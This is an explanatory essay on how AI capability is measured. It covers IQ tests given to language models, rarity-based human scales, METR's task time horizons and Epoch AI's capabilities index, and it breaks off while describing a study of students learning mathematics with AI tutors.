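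Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six models from 2024 a large part of the Wechsler adult test, leaving out the parts that require drawing or handling blocks. Clinical psychologists marked the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, and several models reached the maximum of 150 for working memory. On the visual puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and every other model scored in the lowest 1 per cent. Claude's verbal and visual scores average 113, which describes neither ability well.

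The working-memory scores show that the same test can measure different skills in people and language models. People hear a list of digits once and repeat it from memory, and the Wechsler test stops at nine digits because few people can remember more. A language model has the whole list in its input while it answers, so its perfect score shows that it can copy or reorder text accurately, which is a useful skill.

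Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote a harder set of 428 questions, with lists of up to 1,600 items, and gave it to successive models from Google and OpenAI. One part has 39 algebra problems about balanced scales, which use the same kind of equations but show the scales either in a written description or in a picture. Google's models came close to mastering the written problems but improved much more slowly on the pictures. If the scores reflected only the ability to reason about quantities, they should have risen together in both formats.

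The vocabulary questions failed in another way. The researchers made them harder by choosing rarer words, which separate people with large vocabularies from people with small ones. But rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones, and a question that is hard for people but easy for every model can't help place both on one scale.

### Whether people and AI can share an IQ scale

Measurement invariance, which failed between generations of Norwegian conscripts, has to hold between people and AI before their test scores can be used to compare their intelligence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody has shown that it does and that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had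 died.

Researchers could test for invariance much as with the conscripts, by estimating each question's loading and starting level separately from people's answers and from models' answers. If the two sets of values clearly differ, equal scores don't imply equal ability. Such a study needs answers from many models. One public leaderboard has more than 4,500, but many are modified copies of a few originals, so they resemble a handful of large families more than a random sample of a population.

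Sühr and colleagues illustrate the danger mainly with personality tests. Some questions on these tests are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every question gets 4 on the normal questions and 2 on the reversed ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model averages 3, which is close to the human average on most traits, so it appears to have an ordinary human personality.

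This example is less damaging for IQ tests, because a model that always gives the same answer will do badly on them. A model that scores high on questions it has not seen must have some ability to solve that kind of puzzle. Invariance matters when inferring general intelligence from that ability. Psychologists make this inference for people because people who do well on matrices tend to do well on other mental tests. The 2024 models broke that pattern, with excellent verbal scores and very poor visual ones.

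### Using the score as a predictor

A score could be useful even if it doesn't measure intelligence, as long as it predicts something. Universities care about applicants' test results mostly because they help predict later grades. Similarly, we could rank AI models by their offline scores and check whether the ranking predicts how well they do on outside tasks, such as finding errors in a contract or planning a delivery route.

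This is a reasonable standard, and a test designed for humans can fail it when given to models. Sühr and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality and compared the resulting rankings with the models' behaviour on practical tasks. The rankings did not reliably predict that behaviour. IQ tests might do better, since they already involve solving problems, but this would need a similar check.

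Even a successful check would justify only comparisons between models. Comparing models with people would require the same score to predict the same performance outside the test for both. This seems unlikely at present. A person with an IQ of 136 can almost certainly tell the time, but VentureBeat quotes a commentator who says that GPT-5.5, with the same estimated IQ, fails half the questions on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

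People with high IQs are also fairly reliable on easy questions, whereas a model may answer one correctly and then fail when someone rephrases it. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 to test whether models can answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. Averaging a model's IQ over seven attempts hides this kind of inconsistency.

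### Profiles instead of one number

Any single score depends on how the tester weights its parts. The benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law gets almost six times the weight of chemistry in a simple average, a ratio that no theory of intelligence supports.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a more deliberate weighting. It divides general intelligence into ten domains that each count for 10 per cent of the total score. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities.) Equal weights are easy to understand, but they are still a choice. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory would score 90 per cent, even though a person with no memory could hardly hold a job. Readers would see that weakness if the ten scores were listed separately.

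Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, drop the total altogether. They object that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech, text and movement
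- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others at once.

For each of the ten faculties, testers would give the AI system a varied set of unpublished tasks, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that excelled at reasoning but fell below the human median in learning would probably struggle with some ordinary jobs.

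The framework would meet most of the conditions for a fair comparison with people, but so far it is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of three invented systems and none of a real one. They also report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Their treatment of tools is more debatable. They would test a system together with any software built into it, because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The people would have the same tools, so the comparison would be fair as a contest, but it would measure how well both sides perform with tools.

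Percentiles also have limited use for measuring rates. A rise from the 89th to the 99th percentile is about four times as large on an IQ scale as a rise from the 50th to the 60th, though both are gains of ten percentile points. Once a system outperforms the whole sample, its percentile can't rise further.

### Counting how many people could do the same

We can distinguish between systems above the 99th percentile by how rare their abilities are among people. The Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this for mathematics. It compares the number of American students who reach each stage of the math competitions with the roughly 4.1 million people born in the country each year, then finds the IQ that would be equally rare.

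| Level in the US | People per year | Rarity | Equivalent IQ | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a selective national exam | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1 (2024) |
| Place on the International Mathematical Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| Olympiad gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect Olympiad score | about 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Two Chinese systems (2026) |

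By this measure, AI gained at least 33 points in mathematics in about two years. The conversion is correct, but the rarities are misleading. Most teenagers never train for these competitions, so the number who succeed depends on interest and good teaching as well as ability. The team also has six places however good the students are. If every American student became twice as good at mathematics, a place on the team would be just as rare and would still correspond to an IQ of 170.

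Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to measure rarity more directly. They define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, *p*, who would answer it correctly:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

A question that everyone can answer has level 0, and each step up divides the share of people who can answer by the base, *B*. If 1 per cent of people can answer a question, its level, *L*, is log(100) ÷ log(*B*), which is 2 for a base of 10 and about 2.8 for a base of 5.1.

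| Share who succeed | *B* = 5.1 | *B* = 10 | *B* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

An AI system's level in an ability would then be the level of the questions it can answer. This is easier to interpret than a benchmark percentage, because anyone who knows the base can convert the level back to a number of people.

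Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale. The scale has a natural zero, but doubling a level means squaring the rarity, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and it isn't obvious that this is twice the ability. Equal steps in *L* also add fewer and fewer IQ points. With a base of 10, level 1 corresponds to an IQ of about 119 and level 2 to about 135, a gain of 16 points, while the step from level 3 to level 4 adds only about 9.

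### Estimating the share for the whole world

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had to estimate *p*. They began with text-only questions for which the success rates of particular groups are known. The questions came from the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the UK Biobank's short reasoning test, a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions for testing language models.

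A language model received each question, its correct answer, a description of the test takers and their success rate on that question. It then estimated the success rate for the world's population. Its instructions were to consider differences in age, schooling, health and language, and the fact that adults forget what they learned at school.

To check the method, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger people in a sample, and asked them to estimate the success rate of the whole sample, which was already known. They used five models and 27 wordings of each request.

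On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the true rates. Assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, which covers pupils in many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so they ranked these questions by difficulty better than the models' estimates did.

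Estimating results for the world's adults is harder than either check. Each subgroup was part of the sample whose results the model had to estimate, but most of the world's adults never took any of these tests, so there is no true figure to compare the world estimates with.

Even errors as small as those on ICAR would matter at high levels. If half of all people can answer a question and the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the question's level hardly changes. But with a base of 10, estimating 4 per cent when the true share is 1 per cent lowers the level from 2 to 1.4, and estimating 3 per cent when the true share is 1 in 10,000 lowers it from 4 to 1.5. The method is therefore least reliable at the levels of most interest for the best AI systems.

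### Different abilities have different bases

The levels were originally part of ADeLe, a framework that rates how much a question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model gives each of these a level from 0 to 5 or more, based on written descriptions. As a rule of thumb, each step up was supposed to make success ten times as rare.

To test this rule, Romero and colleagues selected the questions whose main demand was a given ability. They plotted the estimated rarity of success against the ADeLe level and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the base. If a step of one level makes success five times as rare, the base is 5.

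| Ability | Estimated base |
|---|---|
| Volume (roughly, how much material the task involves) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | about 1 |

With these bases, about 1 person in 680 could answer a level-4 question about knowledge, but only 1 in a million could answer a level-4 question about volume. Comparing an AI system's uncorrected levels would therefore overestimate its knowledge relative to its capacity for long tasks. Even after correcting the levels, Romero and colleagues found that current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

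Some of the bases are clearly unreliable. A base of 1 for comprehension means that as many people could answer level 5 questions as level 1 questions, and the formula then fails because it divides by the logarithm of 1, which is zero. For understanding other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few difficult questions. The source tests consist mostly of school questions and short puzzles, which reveal little about very rare abilities.

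### The end of the scale and the changing population

There are about 8 billion people, so the rarest ability anyone can have is 1 in 8 billion. This corresponds to level 9.9 with a base of 10, level 14 with a base of 5.1, or an IQ of about 195. If no living person can do something, *p* is zero and *L* is infinite, so two systems that are better than every human would get the same level, however different they were.

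Chess programs surpassed the best human players in the mid-2000s. They gained more than 600 rating points between 2006 and 2020, but a scale based on how rare an ability is among people would show no progress over those years. Measuring abilities beyond the human range requires contests between machines or tasks with a natural unit of measurement.

In practice, the scale becomes unreliable well before 1 in 8 billion. If one person in a million can answer a question, researchers would have to test about 10 million people to find ten who can, unless they already knew where to look. Competitions find such people more easily, but the estimates of rarity then depend on who enters.

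The scale also shifts when people improve. Suppose 1 per cent of people can solve a certain puzzle, which puts it at level 2 with a base of 10. If scores rose by 3 IQ points a decade for 50 years, about 9 per cent would be able to solve it, and its level would fall to about 1. A machine that could solve puzzles up to that difficulty would drop from level 2 to about level 1 without getting worse. An ageing population could instead make an unchanged machine appear to improve.

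As with IQ norms, the remedy is to choose a reference year, such as 2026, and keep each question's level fixed. If researchers then gave the same questions to new samples of people every few years, they could measure human and machine gains on the same scale. Romero and colleagues instead target "today's world population", which suits a comparison made now but would hide any change in people if the comparison were repeated later.

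## Task length and benchmark indices: one record of progress, two growth rates

The time a task takes a person is one natural unit for measuring machines. METR, a research non-profit, uses it to track AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and reading the results. Epoch AI instead combines scores from many benchmarks into one index with an arbitrary unit. METR's measure has grown exponentially since 2019, while Epoch AI's index has recently risen by a steady number of points a year. The two records cover many of the same models, so most of this difference comes from the units.

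### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The researchers first timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Task | Human time |
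|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.

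AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is 50 per cent), and *b* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t* and has the same form as the Elo formula, with a task in place of the opponent.

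The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour. The curve gives it an 88 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 12 per cent chance on a 50-hour task. It has a 99 per cent chance only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half or less. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

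At its 50 per cent horizon, an AI may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data for 26 AIs and found the same pattern. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. The fitted curves would have predicted about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent.

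The horizon also isn't the length of time an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person that long.

### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days since then, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizons but barely changes how fast they grow.

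METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the test to 228 tasks. Among these, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning; 5 research-engineering projects; and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. The doubling times depend on both the period measured and the set of tasks.

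| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR changed its tasks, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon went from 26 to 61 times as long as GPT-4's, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. The measured growth rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

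The choice of doubling time has a large effect on forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month, at about 167 hours, is five doublings longer. The frontier would reach that length in mid-2028 at 196 days per doubling, or in early 2027 at 89 days.

Both dates also depend on METR being able to keep measuring. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the best models reach its ceiling, as some conscripts may have on the Norwegian matrices test. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

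According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. When METR added this result in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described this result as the last point on the plot. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's fitting rule and excludes models above 16 hours from the trend.

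Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing them takes many hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues had already used 2,529 hours of human attempts, and four attempts at one 40-hour task would add another 160. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that for tasks longer than a day, difficulty for AI might not keep rising with human time in the same way.

A system that could do any task an expert can, however long, with at least a 50 per cent success rate would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, even if that system is only a modest improvement on the one before.

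### How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human time altogether. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

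Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. In an invented example, all slopes are 0.1. An old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one, but neither was tested on the other's benchmark. A third model was tested on both. It scores 90 per cent on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 25 per cent on the hard one, which puts it 11 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 33 points more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is 33 points more capable than the old one.

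Only the difference between *C* and *D* enters the equation, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Under the equation, a ten-point rise on Epoch AI's scale multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the rise starts, about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. Researchers can check this against benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes a broader claim, describing the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The equation does not establish this, and researchers have no similar way to check how impressive a gain is.

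Independent data support the index's ranking of models. *Messier* (2026), which assembles results from many agent benchmarks, fitted a simple item response model to its own mix of tasks and ranked models in an order that agreed with Epoch AI's. It compared only the ranks of 74 models, so the agreement is not evidence about the size of the gaps between them.

Saturation affects the index less than it affects a single benchmark. A model 20 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty on the index should score 98.5 per cent on that benchmark, and 10 more points would raise its score only to 99.8 per cent. Epoch AI can then rely on harder benchmarks, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new ones. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index leaves out models from before 2023, so Epoch AI hasn't shown that it can keep the same scale when all the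 benchmarks are replaced. Epoch AI concedes that developers can train models for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models' capabilities.

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI's latest table is consistent with that pace. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, 12.5 points above GPT-5's score ten months earlier, which is a rate of about 15 points a year.

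### The same models on both scales

The next table combines METR's January estimates with Epoch AI's scores for models that appear in both.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI | Points since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | – | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 4.1 | 141.8 | 15.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 5.1 | 147.1 | 20.9 |
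| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 min | 4.9 | 143.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 5.9 | 150.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 6.5 | 150.0 | 23.8 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's horizon rose 61-fold and Epoch AI's index rose 24 points. Each later model gained between 3.5 and 4.1 index points for every doubling of its horizon. The index is therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, so a horizon that doubles at a steady rate appears as a straight line on the index. If Epoch AI instead reported 2 raised to the power of one quarter of each score, its index would also rise about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

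The number of index points equivalent to one doubling of task length depends on the set of tasks used. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated about 5 points per doubling. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 4.7 doublings apart on METR's original tasks, which works out to 5.1 points per doubling. On the enlarged set, the figure is 4.0 points per doubling.

Nguyen and Fithian provide a cleaner demonstration, because both of their scales come from the same attempts at the same tasks. They first dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their more flexible curve was nearly flat for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes, so these tasks were about equally hard for AIs. On this curve, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less extra ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Their models predicted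 results on held-out tasks somewhat better than METR's method did, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch may partly reflect overhead that makes short tasks longer without making them harder. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

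Nguyen and Fithian then estimated each AI's ability without converting it to minutes. With the best choice of unit and starting point, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's horizons fit the abilities more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's chart can therefore serve as a fairly good record of ability, although the minutes marked on its axis are doubtful between 2 and 30.

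Measured by the horizon, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that took people about 61 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete at the same success rate. The ratio is meaningful because minutes have a true zero, but it compares task lengths and doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 61 times as capable. The index's equation predicts that a model improving from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's would go from 18 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 2 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

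*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that capabilities rose linearly over time even though its model used no dates. METR also leaves release dates out when it estimates horizons. The steady trend on each scale is therefore a real finding, not a product of the method. Whether we call the progress exponential or linear depends on which scale we plot, just as a linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in the underlying strengths.

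Both records also show progress speeding up. The frontier of the index rose about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and much faster after that. METR's doubling times are shorter for recent periods. Choosing new anchor models couldn't produce the speedup in the index, because it would stretch the early and late parts of the line equally. Compressing the top of the scale could remove the speedup, but it would also abandon the equal steps in odds that make the index fit its data.

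### Why neither record contains a human rate

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. If METR timed a new group of professionals who were twice as fast on every task, every task would count as half as long, and GPT-5's horizon would drop from 214 to 107 minutes with no change in GPT-5. At the pace measured since 2023, the frontier horizon doubles every 131 days, so people would have to halve their working times just as often to keep it constant. METR combines its human attempts into one time for each task, so its data can't show whether people are getting faster or slower.

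Measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the people who maintained one of METR's own code repositories. On four real problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

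If METR had timed people who already knew the code, and the same ratio held throughout, every horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter. At 131 days per doubling, models would have reached each horizon 10 to 18 months later. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would be divided by the same number. The models' results on these problems were roughly what would be expected from the contractors' times and worse than would be expected from the maintainers' times, so METR recommends reading a horizon as the time the work would take someone with little prior context.

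Counting only successful attempts introduces another bias. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and those who fail tend to be the ones who would have needed the most time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they therefore underestimated the length of the longest tasks, and so the models' horizons.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors whose work defined the scale, treating them like the AI agents, and got about 1.5 hours. By that figure, o3 had overtaken the contractors by April 2025. But Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. The contractors could spend up to 8 hours on a task, but the payment scheme gave them a reason to abandon a hard task early and start another. The comparison is therefore poor evidence even of whether o3 or the contractors had the longer horizon.

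Epoch AI's index doesn't include people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, by treating each group as another test-taker. The first difficulty was that a single scale couldn't describe both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

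The lab therefore replaced the single capability with four. By late August 2026, the best models were above all nine groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled generalists at long computer-based tasks, and probably better than average adults but worse than experts at abstract puzzles. The science result depends heavily on broad recall, since even specialists with doctorates scored 43 per cent on a chemistry benchmark where the best model scored 81.

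These placements are uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so they had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of their ten runs produced a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles. The researchers also treated each human group's level as fixed, so their method can estimate when models overtake a group but not whether the group itself has improved.

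### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program marks the answers, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as having to use up a limited resource or react to events in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

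Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, losing about 8 percentage points of success for each extra point of messiness. But they improved just as fast on messier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half. This is fairly good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks, but it doesn't show what happens at levels of messiness METR didn't test. METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored by automatic checks.

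The level of the horizon varies even more between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of a wide range of workplace tasks, also found human time a poor predictor. A single time horizon for AI as a whole would therefore mean very little.

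### The case for measuring in minutes

Defenders of the time horizon mostly accept these limits but argue that the alternatives are worse. Percentages on separate benchmarks can't be compared, and each benchmark soon saturates. No single benchmark could usefully test both GPT-2 and a model from 2025. An index solves this problem, but its points mean nothing outside the index. Most people don't know what 24 ECI points represent, but anyone who has held a job understands the difference between a task that takes a few minutes and one that takes half a day.

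*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, calls expert time "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive". *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), written outside METR, similarly describes human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that the method measures something real. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support that inference, since METR's horizons track ability closely across its full task set.

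Unlike index points, working time also has a price. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of successful AI runs with the pay of a software engineer at about $144 an hour, and found that more than 80 per cent of the runs cost less than a tenth of the engineer's pay for the same work. An employer deciding what to delegate needs to know roughly how much paid work a system can take over, how reliably and at what cost, and task length is the closest measure of this.

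This is a strong argument for using minutes to describe what machines can do. But minutes are convenient because they hold human performance fixed, so the argument for using them to compare rates of improvement is weaker.

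## People working with AI: assisted gains and unaided skill

Measuring machine capability by how many minutes the same work takes people treats human performance as fixed. But many people now do such work with AI, and some do it faster or better than before. Whether this means human ability is growing faster depends on whether the tool counts as part of the person.

### Whether a tool counts as part of the person

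In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto believed it too, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

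Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts what it says. He also wrote in it only what he had already accepted, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition mattered. If it does, an AI system is a worse candidate than a notebook for being part of someone's mind, because it gives people answers they have never worked out or checked. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also object that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it.

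James Flynn described another way people gain from their surroundings. He thought modern people see the world through "scientific spectacles", which earlier generations lacked. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, an American in 1900 might have said people use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child says both are mammals, which earns more marks on an IQ test. Flynn drew on interviews from the 1930s in which the psychologist Alexander Luria asked Central Asian villagers to reason about places they had never seen. Many refused, even though he gave them all the facts they needed.

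Schools and other people supply these habits of thought, but the habits stay with a person who sits an exam with only a pencil. A chatbot doesn't. An unaided test therefore counts what culture has taught people and leaves out what their tools do for them. (A permanent brain interface would blur this line.)

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, treating AI as part of the people who use it undermines a comparison of rates, because the AI's progress then counts on both sides. Suppose people score 60 on a test without AI in both 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the best AI system rises from 50 to 90, and people working with it rise from 65 to 90. The whole 25-point gain comes from the machine, since anyone could get 90 by copying its answers. If assisted scores count as human ability, a machine can never outscore people who are willing to copy its answers.

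### Three results that headlines mix

AI can improve the work people do with it, change how much they learn, or weaken a skill they already had. Headline writers often treat these three effects as one.

A hypothetical student scores 50 on a test before a course. She practises with AI, scores 80 on the practice problems, and then scores 55 on a final test without it. A similar student who also started at 50 but never used AI scores 60 on the same final test. AI improved the first student's practice work and halved what she learned, but she lost no skill, because her final score was not below 50. To distinguish reduced learning from lost skill, researchers need unaided scores from before and after the course, as well as a comparison group.

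### Mathematics practice with two AI tutors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics.

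One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

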